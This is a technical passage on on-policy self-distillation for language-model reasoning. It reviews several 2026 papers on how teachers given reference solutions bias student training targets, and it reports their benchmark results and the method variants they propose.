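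average over z from p(z|x) of (1/T) Σ_t D(p_teacher(·|x, s, z_<t) ‖ p_θ(·|x, z_<t))

where s is the solution, T is the length of the response, the dot stands for all possible next tokens, and D is a divergence such as Kullback–Leibler. Only the student's probabilities change.

Three papers proposed the method in early 2026: *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues), *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues) and *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues). *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) says the method is popular because it gives a training signal at every token, needs no larger model as a teacher, and trains the student on text the student writes itself.

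The samples no longer have proposal bias, but the targets do, because a prompted teacher doesn't give each token its posterior probability. In the egg example, the student opens with "19" once in a thousand responses and the teacher gives that opening a probability of one half. This target applies to the first token of every response, so the student is affected even when it doesn't write "19", and no correctness filter can remove the bias.

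The student also can't see the solution that the teacher's preferences depend on. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best the student can do is match the teacher's average over all the solutions the teacher might have been given. Suppose the student can't yet distinguish two questions whose answers are 19 and 23. If the teacher opens with the right answer half the time on each, the student learns to guess, opening with each number a quarter of the time.

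That paper also measured how much a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher benefits from different information when it continues the student's failed attempts. It reached the correct answer in 77% of cases with the full solution, 61% with only the final answer and 37% with neither. A bare answer therefore helps the teacher considerably, but it seems to make poor targets. In *Train Ahead, Distill Back* (2026), students scored as follows:

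| What the teacher saw | Student's score |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 19.0 |
| Reference solution | 20.8 |
| A correct response by the student | 27.5 |
| The same response without its final boxed answer | 25.8 |

The bare answer changed the teacher's predictions most on tokens that state an answer and least on reasoning tokens. This fits the earlier finding in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* that an answer-only teacher lowers accuracy.

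In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, the most thorough audit so far, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. On problems that the model had failed 12 times, giving the teacher the solution raised its accuracy from at most 3% to between 41% and 64%. But in a blind review of the improved responses, a third closely reproduced the supplied solution and fewer than half were self-contained derivations.

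Even with the solution, the teacher flagged only 13% to 25.5% of partial responses that contained an error, and at the two larger model sizes it flagged fewer than it did without the solution. Choosing between possible continuations by the teacher's preferences improved success reliably only for the smallest model. These results are problems for a method that relies on the teacher to correct the student token by token.

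Qiu and Agarwal then trained students with teachers given only the problem. The largest gains came when the teacher used Qwen3's thinking mode and the student did not. In that setup, students scored higher with these teachers than with teachers also given the solution, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points from the smallest model to the largest, although the 1.4-point difference could be chance. When teacher and student used the same mode, neither mode gave lasting gains. Much of the apparent learning from solutions was therefore transfer from the model's thinking mode to its ordinary mode. Adhinarta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in mathematics.

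*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, concludes that the same information can harm thinking models and help ordinary instruction-tuned ones. It attributes the harm to the kind of information rather than to self-distillation. It considers information safe if the student could reconstruct it from the input available at test time. A general strategy can meet that condition, but the answer to a problem the student can't solve does not.

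Two variants change how the solution enters training. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the student on the teacher's responses and rewards the teacher for success and for staying close to the student. This brings back hinted samples, now drawn from a proposal that is itself trained. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* describes a more cautious use, in which the reward still determines whether a response becomes more or less likely and the solution-aware probabilities affect only the size of the change. A teacher that favors early answers could then amplify a lucky guess, but it couldn't make a wrong guess more likely.
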